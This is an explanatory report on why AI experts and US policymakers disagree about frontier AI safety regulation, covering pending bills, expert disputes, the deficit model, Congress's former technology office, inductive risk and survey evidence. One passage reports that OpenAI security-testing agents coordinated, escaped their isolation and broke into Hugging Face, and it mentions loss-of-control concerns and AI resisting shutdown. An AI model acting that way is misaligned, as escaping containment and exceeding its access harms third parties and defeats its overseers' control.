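# Why experts and policymakers disagree about AI safety regulation: missing information, values, interests, or divided experts

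## What the disagreement is about, and what can cause it

AI safety regulation means binding rules that aim to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these systems. People worry about harms ranging from cyberattacks and help with biological weapons to humans losing control of the systems. Many AI researchers want governments to impose such rules, but many governments decline. The exceptions include the EU, whose parliament approved the AI Act in 2024, and several American states, which have passed their own laws. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, where the federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements.

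At least four explanations could account for why some governments decline, and each leads to different advice about what would change their decision. A natural guess, which may be right, is that their officials do not know enough.

In this report, an expert is a person who does research on AI systems, their risks or their governance. This includes university scientists and researchers employed by AI companies. It excludes chief executives and investors who do no research themselves, although press accounts often group them with researchers. A policymaker is an elected official, minister, senior civil servant or legislative staffer who shapes or votes on rules.

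### Who disagrees with whom

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are among the experts who want action. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they ask governments to prepare for a sudden acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their requests are milder than their warnings. They say policymakers should "consider" requiring independent evaluation and requiring companies to report how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is blunter. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human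 intelligence, to Russian roulette.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, disagrees. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents of AI systems acting outside their limits were "totally preventable". Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, calls extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. Both reject the predictions of catastrophe that motivate the strictest proposals, but neither treats AI as harmless. Ng counts cyberattacks among the real risks and wants better testing.

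Policymakers also disagree with one another. President Trump has called the renewed safety fears a "hoax", and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, says companies can choose to slow down and the threat of lawsuits already punishes dangerous products, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Meanwhile, members of Congress from both parties have drafted binding rules. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected county, city and township officials whether government should regulate AI. The share who agreed rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Those officials do not write national law, the question covered AI regulation of any kind, and the surveys predate today's systems, but the results still make it hard to argue that policymakers as a group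 oppose rules.

Many people who disagree about AI regulation want rules, but different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate in which a Republican state legislator from Utah, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight. They disagreed about preemption, which is when a national law stops states from making their own rules on a subject. An official's vote against one bill is therefore not enough to conclude that the official wants no rules.

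### What the rules would require

The proposals before Congress in late 2026 combine five ideas:

- Testing before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to new models for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, so that it can look for capabilities that would help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. As MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains, release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its own deadline. An executive order that Trump issued in June provides for government access on a voluntary basis only.
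- Audits, in which outside inspectors check a company's safety practices. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, a Commerce Department official could license the inspectors. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. That is one legal way to draw the line around "frontier".
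- Incident reports. Companies would have to tell the government when something goes wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell's list, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarizes, includes loss of control over autonomous systems and the failure of critical safeguards.
- Shutdown powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers to keep the technical means to turn their systems off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".
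- Bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

These differ widely in what they would cost and what they might prevent. Even legislators who write a bill together can disagree about its terms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws standing, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

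### Five kinds of claim, and interests

A disagreement about a rule may stem from any of several kinds of underlying disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast conversations about AI, sorts the premises of an argument into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The distinction is useful because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

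Claims about present facts, such as how much of its own research an AI company has handed over to AI systems, can be settled with data. But the companies hold most of the data, as Chan and colleagues point out. Resolving a factual dispute may therefore require a reporting rule, and whether to have that rule is part of the disagreement.

Forecasts are about what will happen. For example, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. People can revise their estimates as evidence comes in, and they will eventually find out whether that forecast was right. But people who want to prevent a catastrophe can't wait to see whether it happens, so both sides have to argue from partial evidence.

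People can agree that something happened and disagree about why. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated, got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. LeCun does not dispute the break-in, but he told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that their enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed". Chan and colleagues say the same event illustrates how AI systems could slip out of their makers' control. Experiments can narrow this disagreement by testing whether agents still get out of a sound enclosure. Claims about the effects of regulation are harder to test, though Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December debate, thinks states can do it by trying different approaches. If he is right, broad federal preemption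 of state rules would remove some of the evidence that Congress needs.

People can disagree because they use one word for different things. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes the summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, which describes superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list other criteria from the bill, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured computers without permission. Someone who has read only the first description may picture a far-off machine, while someone who has read only the second may think of systems that companies already run. These two might argue about a ban for an hour before noticing that they mean different systems. Once they clarify what they mean, they may find that they agree, or that they disagree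 about something else.

Disagreements about values concern what is desirable, such as how much liberty or growth to give up for a given reduction in danger, or how heavily to weigh people not yet born. More information is unlikely to settle these disagreements, and Koçak and colleagues point to bargaining, partial political settlements and moral reframing (putting a proposal in terms of the other side's values). The parties can also leave the difference unresolved. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. They proposed it for divided AI policy scholars, but legislators often make such agreements too.

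Interests are not on the list, because an interest is not a claim that could be true or false. It is something a person stands to gain or lose, such as money, votes, a career or an advantage for their country. Each side points to the other's interests. The investor Steve Eisman argues that AI companies are manufacturing a crisis to win rules that would protect them from competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, sees no need for new laws, and Senator Elizabeth Warren responds that he cannot be trusted. Experts have interests as well. Some of Chan's coauthors draw salaries from AI companies, and LeCun has founded one. None of this shows that anyone is wrong. Another briefing on the risk does little to change a position based on an interest. Such a position changes when it becomes less beneficial to hold, for example after an election or through a trade. The original FRONTIER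 Act was structured as a trade in which developers would have accepted audits and incident reports and avoided new state obligations on the same subjects.

### A worked example

Suppose that a legislature is considering one rule, such as mandatory audits. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, r the share of that risk that the rule removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the rule in the same units as L. The rule is worth having if

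p × r × L > C

or, dividing both sides by r × L, if p is greater than C / (r × L). With r = 0.2, L = 1,000 and C = 5, the threshold is 5 / 200, or 2.5%. Three officials apply the formula:

| Official | Estimate of p | Cost C | Expected benefit (p × r × L) | Threshold for p | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 5 | 2 | 2.5% | Opposes |
| Second | 5% | 5 | 10 | 2.5% | Supports |
| Third | 5% | 15 | 10 | 7.5% | Opposes |

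The third official agrees with the second about the danger. He puts the cost at 15 because he fears the rule would make his country lose its lead over a rival state.

Now suppose a researcher briefs all three officials and makes a convincing case that the risk is 5%. The first official raises his estimate from 1% to 5%, which raises the expected benefit from 2 to 10, and he changes sides. The third already believed the risk was 5%, and the briefing doesn't address his objection. The researcher would have to raise his estimate above 7.5% to persuade him on risk alone.

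The third official's position reflects both his values and a forecast, though an onlooker may see only that he cares more about national strength. His extra cost of 10 is how bad it would be to lose the lead multiplied by how likely the rule is to cause that loss. Say he rates the loss at 20 and the chance at 50%. If he learned that the chance was nearer 10%, the extra cost would fall to about 2 and the total to about 7, which is less than the benefit of 10. He would then support the rule with his values unchanged. Any chance below 25% would be enough. An official who rated the loss at 100 and the chance at 10% would start from the same total of 15, but would support the rule only if the chance fell below 5%. The same stated position can therefore be easy or hard to change, depending on how much of it rests on a forecast.

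Trump and Obernolte both want the United States to lead in AI, but they disagree on this forecast of how a rule would affect that lead. Trump says the United States must not slow down, so that it does not lose to China. Obernolte, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), presents his bill as a way to keep the country "the global leader in AI".

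The other terms matter as much as p. Sacks's point about lawsuits is in effect an argument that r is small, because a new law removes little further risk if liability already makes companies careful. If r falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold rises to 10%, and even the second official opposes the rule. Values most clearly affect L, which is larger for someone who counts harm to future generations. Because r and C differ between proposals, an official can consistently support incident reports and oppose a ban without changing their estimate of p.

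Experts differ over p much more than the three officials do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses at the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that run from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99%. Stix and Maas observe that scholars also disagree about how probable a harm must be to justify far-reaching action, and about what sort of evidence counts. An official who wants to see actual cases before he acts may decline to name any value of p, and the formula does not cover his position.

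### Four explanations and what they predict

On the information view, policymakers would largely agree with concerned experts if the research reached them in a usable form. Like the first official, they have too low a p. This view makes the boldest prediction, which is that support for AI safety regulation rises in every party as officials become better informed, and that the best-informed officials support it most.

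On the values view, experts and policymakers weigh outcomes, liberties and risks differently. If so, better-informed officials should come to agree with experts about the danger but still disagree with them about the rules. That disagreement could even grow if officials interpret new evidence in light of what they already want.

According to the interests view, money, electoral support, careers or national advantage decide positions on both sides. Information may change what an official privately believes, but the official's vote doesn't change until the incentives do. The values view would equally explain a briefing that changed beliefs but not votes. Interests are the more likely cause if officials change their votes after an election or a change of donor, with no new evidence.

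The divided-experts view is that policymakers disagree with some experts because experts disagree with one another. If so, officials who are better informed will know more about that disagreement. Their opinions should divide much as the experts' do, and an official who hears from Hinton should reach a different view from one who hears from LeCun.

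## The case that policymakers lack information

National legislators vote on farming, taxes, defense and health, usually with a small staff and little technical training. Research on frontier AI comes out every week, mostly in papers that researchers write for one another. A legislator might have no objection to AI safety regulation and still do nothing, because nobody has explained to her, in terms she can use, what the danger is or which rule would reduce it.

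In its strongest form, the information view doesn't require officials to be foolish or indifferent. Evidence that they lack knowledge is easy to find. Researchers who brief parliamentarians report that many of them know very little about the risks, and many American local officials say they feel ill-informed about AI. There is much less evidence that knowing more would change their position.

### The deficit model and its critics

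Social scientists call this general idea the deficit model, mostly as a criticism. It is the assumption that people reject scientific advice because they lack knowledge, and that supplying it will change their minds. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces the name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society, wrote for a workshop in May 1988. Wynne and his coauthor Robin Millar linked the view to a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which urged scientists to explain their work to the public. Nerlich found little sign of the view in the report. The Royal Society did expect public understanding to improve decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made".

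Critics of the deficit model may have begun with a caricature, though some scientists do think this way. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) argue in *The lure of rationality* that the model persists partly because scientists' training leads them to believe that the public processes information rationally.

The standard objection is that more information often doesn't change people's minds. People also judge a scientific claim by their values, their religion and their trust in whoever is making it, and extra facts don't affect those. The evidence for this objection is less one-sided than its popularity suggests. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 studies from many countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing about science and viewing it favorably, though it left most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be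 What You Think* (2026), a commentary in *Science Communication*, argues that blanket warnings against the deficit model get in the way of asking what different kinds of information do.

Defenders of the information view can also reply that officials have more reason than the public to learn about AI policy. Officials have to vote on it and may have to defend their votes afterwards, while most people's opinions will hardly affect it. If members of the public know little about the subject, the likely cause is lack of interest, which more information won't fix. Officials who know little probably lack time and staff, which others can provide.

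This reply seems right about attention but is weaker on persuasion, because an official also has more to lose than an ordinary citizen by accepting a conclusion that her party or donors dislike. Trials that gave politicians evidence directly test whether it persuades them. The history of the US Congress provides a different kind of test, because its members asked for technical advice, received it for 23 years, and then stopped funding it.

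### How Congress gained and lost its technical office

In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained at a hearing that members had "to take a great deal on faith" when they judged the executive branch's decisions. Senator Edward Bartlett added that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had designed a program and would spend its money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* collects a decade of such statements. The members wanted knowledge, especially from sources independent of the people they were supposed to oversee.

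Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it early analysis of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A bipartisan board of members from both chambers supervised the work. The office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. *The OTA Legacy*, by the office's staff, distinguishes its work from that of two other agencies that serve Congress. The Congressional Research Service supplied quick information on bills and the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programs, while the Office of Technology Assessment went deeper into the technical questions.

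Republicans who had promised to shrink the government closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Closing the office saved little by federal standards, since its budget was $22 million a year. A senator's attempt to rescue it failed by 54 votes to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from COSSA, an association of social science societies. Critics also said that the office's reports took too long for the legislative calendar, that some were biased, and that only a narrow group in Congress benefited from them.

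The Government Accountability Office (GAO) slowly took over the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the GAO set up a larger science and technology unit and announced plans to expand the unit from 49 analysts to 140. The House voted that year to spend $6 million on reviving the old office, but the final budget did not include the money. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly require funding.

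The episode supports the claim that Congress gave up technical capacity. Bartlett's complaint also applies to AI, where the companies that would have to follow the rules employ many of the experts and hold much of the data. But Congress chose to have less advice after two decades of experience with the office, and has since declined to reverse that choice. A legislator who thought the office was biased was unlikely to be persuaded by another of its reports. Many observers credited the office with shaping laws on energy, health care and other subjects, but that doesn't show how often its reports changed a vote that party or interest would otherwise have decided.

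### Two communities

Officials may not use the reports that analysts write for them. In 1979 Nathan Caplan, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, offered an explanation that became known as the "two communities" theory. He argued that researchers and officials live in separate worlds, with different languages, values and rewards. He drew on interviews that he and his colleagues held in 1973 and 1974 with 204 senior officials in the US executive branch about their use of social science.

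Researchers and officials also work on different timescales. Researchers build careers by publishing careful, original work for other researchers, and may spend years on a question. Officials get credit for dealing with this month's problem, and need an answer that a minister can repeat in public. So research can go unread even if everyone involved is intelligent and well-meaning. On this theory, sending officials more papers would achieve little, and it would help much more to have someone who understood both research and government.

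Later evidence suggests that Caplan divided researchers and policymakers too sharply. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and interviews with 126 public servants. Some officials valued and used academic research much more than others, and the article calls the picture of two communities potentially "misleading and flawed".

The broadest look at the obstacles comes from Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*. They collected 145 studies, mostly about health policy, and counted how many reported each factor as a hindrance or a help:

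| Factor | Studies reporting it as a barrier | Studies reporting it as a help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Other pressures on policy | 26 | 5 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationships with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

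These findings give some support to the information view, because better summaries and better timing could lower the most common barriers, and personal contact seems to help. But the counts measure how often people mention a factor, which may differ from how much it matters. Most of the studies reported perceptions, and only 11 reported observations of evidence in use. Academics helped write 137 of the studies, and policymakers helped write three. Oliver and colleagues warn that self-reports on such a contentious subject may be unreliable. An official can more comfortably tell an interviewer that the research arrived too late than that she ignored it because her party opposed it.

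An official can also use evidence without agreeing with the person who presents it, for example by reading a paper on AI risk, taking it seriously and still voting against the bill. An earlier review, which Oliver and colleagues set out to update, found that confirming existing policy was one of the main things that helped research get used. Experts who want new rules for AI are instead asking officials to change policy.

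### What "AI" means to researchers and in policy documents

Researchers and policymakers use even the term "AI" differently. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed two groups of AI researchers in 2019, of 98 and 86 people, and compared their definitions of AI with those in 40 policy documents. They sorted the definitions by whether each described AI as resembling human thought and behavior, or as reasoning correctly and achieving set goals.

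In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred a definition of AI that does not compare it with humans. Only 18 people in the first survey wrote their own definition, but 72% of those definitions also made no such comparison. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared AI with humans, and 15 of the 40 documents gave recommendations about AI without defining it.

This can cause problems once a law is in force. About 80% of the researchers in the first survey classified automated license plate readers as AI. In earlier work on city technology policy, some of the same authors had found that government employees did not. If a city passed a rule on "AI", its staff might not apply the rule to the license plate readers they already had.

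Krafft and colleagues did not survey any policymakers, which weakens the comparison. They inferred officials' ideas from documents, some of which were written by campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Any gap between the researchers and the documents may therefore partly reflect differences between engineers and public relations departments.

The paper's conclusion also counts against the expectation that informed officials would worry more about catastrophe. The paper warned that defining AI by its likeness to humans could lead officials to pay too much attention to hypothetical future machines and too little to systems already in use. Of the AI researchers surveyed, 83% agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI, and 42% said the same of existential threats. An official who had adopted those researchers' views in 2019 might well have wanted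 rules on police software. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, and perhaps researchers' answers have too. Still, learning what AI researchers know would not necessarily lead an official to support AI safety regulation.

### Do skeptical experts lack information too?

If even AI researchers dismiss the risks because they haven't read about them, officials probably do as well. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the main evidence for this argument. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

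He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

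Many respondents knew little about the safety ideas. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the ideas better were also more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

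There are good reasons to doubt that a lack of information explains why some people think the risks are overstated. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run in either direction, since people who already worry about AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it and learn its vocabulary.

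The safety researchers in the sample add another problem. There were ten of them at most, and most came from the same Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey. They disagreed much more strongly than the others that catastrophic risks are overstated, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose that they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is an invented but plausible figure, and that among everyone else familiarity had no connection with worry at all. The correlation in the whole sample would still be

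0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × (−1.5) ≈ −0.18

where 0.09 is the safety researchers' share of the sample and 0.91 is everyone else's. That is most of the effect, from a handful of people whose job is to know and worry about these things. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much of it remains.

The survey also included a small experiment, which is a better test of whether information causes concern. Participants each read one of four short texts, assigned at random, then rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the fear of misaligned AI. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and even sharply different texts drew similar responses. Since 87 people got that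 far, each text had only about 22 readers, who spent a few minutes on it. The experiment doesn't show what a month of study or a trusted adviser would do, but it was the only part of the survey that tested cause and effect, and it found no clear sign that information changes experts' minds.

Some prominent skeptics know the arguments well. LeCun debated instrumental convergence in public with Russell and Bengio in 2019 and was not persuaded. The most worried respondents in Field's survey were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could argue, on the same kind of evidence, that concern about catastrophe comes from not knowing how the systems work.

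### What technologists don't know about law

Policymakers also complain that AI safety advocates lack information. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) describes about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to the AI safety movement. Only one person knew that AI rules might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and he had learned it from Rinehart's writing. Rinehart also searched two online forums used by AI safety advocates and found no mention of the main court cases that would bear on a pause in AI development.

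American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so a law that requires companies to get permission before releasing a model may face a constitutional challenge. Rinehart thought that SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, probably violated the First Amendment. He also thought it conflicted with a federal law on the privacy of stored data and with the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. No court ruled on these objections, because the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

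A dozen conversations are a small sample, and Rinehart is not neutral: he works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, and he wants AI development to go faster. His claim that all AI regulation has First Amendment problems goes further than many lawyers would. But his account fits Caplan's theory, in which each community lacks knowledge that the other takes for granted.

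An official who opposes a safety bill may still understand the risk it addresses. Suppose a legislator's lawyers tell her that a court would probably strike down a licensing bill. She votes against it, and the researcher who briefed her concludes that she never understood the danger, though she may have understood it well. In that case, another briefing on the risk wouldn't change her vote, but a redrafted bill that her lawyers thought could survive in court might.

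## The case that values and party divide them

A legislator may understand both the danger and the law and still vote against a safety bill because she cares more about something the bill would harm. On the values view, many legislators who vote against AI safety regulation do so for this reason. Some scholars also argue that more research can make such a dispute worse.

### How research can deepen a dispute

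Sarewitz (2004), who studies science policy, notes in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that governments had paid for a great deal of research on nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and climate change, partly to settle political arguments. The arguments had often grown instead. He thinks the scientists did their job well, but that nature is so complicated that honest research turns up a huge number of facts, and anyone who wants to act has to choose which of them matter. People with different values choose differently, so each side ends up with respectable evidence for what it already wanted. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

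Sarewitz also thinks that scientific disciplines carry values of their own. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified corn had got into native Mexican varieties. Their strongest scientific critics engineered individual plants, while their supporters mostly studied ecosystems. One geneticist judged the paper by the standards of his laboratory and called it worthless. An ecologist agreed that half of it was weak but thought the other half was well supported and important. Sarewitz suggests that crop designers tend to notice the benefits they planned, while ecologists tend to notice unplanned effects. If so, excluding everyone with a financial interest would not have ended the argument.

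Uncertainty can also grow as the stakes rise. For over a decade, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that water moved through the rock at Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, at 0.1 to 1 millimeter a year. The low figure suited the department, which wanted to build there. Outside reviewers then pushed the department to dig a tunnel and sample the rock. The samples suggested a flow perhaps ten times faster, and seven outside experts put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimeters a year.

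Sarewitz proposes that people debate values openly first and bring in research once they have agreed on goals. He points out that the United States passed its main environmental laws around 1970, when scientists knew much less about the environment than they did in 2004. He also proposes a "quiet period" in deadlocked disputes, during which anyone making a scientific claim in public would also have to declare their values and interests.

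This explains stalemates well, but his cases are mostly disputes that had already stalled, so we can't tell from them how often research settles a question before it becomes a public fight. He discusses one apparent success, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and gives much of the credit to diplomacy and to DuPont's invention of substitutes. Values are also hard to settle without facts, because how much economic growth a legislator would give up for safety depends on how large she thinks the danger is.

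The argument partly fits AI. LeCun and Chan and colleagues accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but use the break-in to support opposite conclusions. However, environmental scientists had decades of public data to select from, whereas AI companies keep much of their data private. Some disputes about AI may persist because people share too few facts, and more evidence could still help in those cases.

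### How much evidence is enough

Two people can agree on the evidence and disagree about whether it is sufficient. Evidence almost never rules out error, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and a sensible decision depends on which error would be worse. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence "inductive risk", an idea Heather Douglas revived in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000).

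One of Douglas's examples is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A scientist who counts the borderline slides as cancer may exaggerate the danger and cause needless regulation, while one who doesn't may understate it and leave people exposed. Scientists have to choose, and they can't learn from the slides which mistake matters more.

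With AI safety regulation, the two errors are a rule that turns out to be needless and a rule that comes too late. Let N be the cost of a needless rule, M the cost of not having a rule in time, and p the probability that the danger is real. Acting is the better choice if

p × M > (1 − p) × N

or, rearranged, if p is greater than N / (N + M). An official who thinks lateness 19 times as bad as needlessness should act once p passes 1/20, or 5%. One who thinks it only three times as bad should wait until p passes 25%. If both put p at 10%, they will vote on opposite sides without disagreeing about any fact. (The worked example on audits has the same structure. There a needless rule cost 5 and a missing one cost 200 − 5 = 195, which gives the threshold of 2.5%.)

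People who mainly fear unnecessary regulation can argue that its harm is hard to see, because nobody notices a medicine or company that was never created, and that bad laws tend to stay on the books. People who mainly fear regulating too late reply that a catastrophe can't be reversed the way a law can be repealed. Part of this disagreement is factual. If legislatures usually repeal failed technology rules, the first group should worry less about passing one.

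Douglas's argument also applies to the research. Suppose a team tests whether an AI system could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The team has to pick the score at which it will call the system dangerous, and setting that cutoff lower means more false alarms and fewer misses. Its report to the government will therefore contain a judgment about which error is worse. An official who weighs the errors differently has a reason to discount the report, even if she accepts every measurement in it.

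The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to this kind of argument in 1956, saying that scientists should state probabilities and leave the decision to others. That would help, but researchers make many choices before they have a probability to state, including how to count a borderline slide. A more modest fix is for the team testing for virus knowledge to publish its cutoff and show what the result would have been with a stricter or looser one, so that the official can apply her own weights.

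### Why better reasoning may not bring agreement

In the disagreements described so far, the two sides agree about the facts but weigh outcomes differently. Values may also affect what people believe the facts are. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that match the values of one's groups. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it fits what one already believes or wants.

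Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this idea against the deficit model in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. If people underrate climate change because they don't understand science, those who understand it best should worry most. But if people fit their beliefs to their group, the best reasoners in opposing groups should disagree most, because they are better at finding support for their group's position. The researchers asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change posed, and combined tests of their basic scientific knowledge and skill with numbers into one score. They also measured whether people favored hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility.

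On average, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change. But worry rose with scores among people who favored equality and collective responsibility, and fell among those who favored hierarchy and individual freedom. The two groups disagreed most at the top of the scale. The paper's abstract attributes this to a conflict between the interest everyone shares in society using the best available science and each person's interest in agreeing with the people close to them. An ordinary voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but he could lose friends over it.

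There is another explanation that involves no bias at all. People start with different beliefs about who is reliable, and those beliefs alone could produce the pattern. Suppose two people both begin by giving a danger a 50% chance of being real. One trusts a newspaper that says it is real, and the other trusts a newspaper that says it isn't. Each report that a reader understands doubles the odds in the direction it points. These numbers are invented:

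| Reader's skill | Reports understood | Belief, if they trust the worried paper | Belief, if they trust the calm paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| High | 4 | 94% | 6% | 88 points |

Everyone in the table updates correctly on the evidence they consider good, and the skilled readers still end up much further apart. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar objection to research on climate opinion in 2019. The 2012 survey questioned each person once and varied nothing, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment has a better chance of doing so if it gives both groups the same evidence from a source that neither has reason to distrust.

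Whether an official distrusts the messenger or is protecting her group's position, it makes sense for whoever briefs her to start by finding a messenger her own party trusts. According to *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that information can still help if no group feels that accepting it would betray their side. An official who only distrusted the earlier messenger should then change her mind, while one who is protecting her group's position will look for something wrong with the new messenger too.

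The study covered the public and climate change, an issue on which the American parties had already split, so it may not apply to officials and AI. Officials might do better, because their decisions have consequences. They might also do worse, because legislators have staff who can prepare counterarguments to what experts tell them. The political scientist Arthur Lupia commented in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy* that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to prepare such counterarguments.

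### What local officials thought before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials about AI in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. They sampled officials at random from places with more than 1,000 residents, though officials could decline to take part.

Democrats and Republicans in the survey expected much the same from AI but differed on policy. Party made a statistically significant difference to two of the 17 questions about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, which covered subjects such as surveillance, jobs and war. Those two were about physical health and quality of life, and Republicans expected less benefit on both. Party made a significant difference to 13 of the 15 policies listed, and Democrats were more favorable to all 13.

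This roughly fits the values view, since people with similar expectations wanted different policies. The comparison is flawed because several of the policies, such as higher corporate taxes and a universal basic income, divided the parties long before anyone connected them with AI. But the gap also appeared on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and on checking hiring software for bias.

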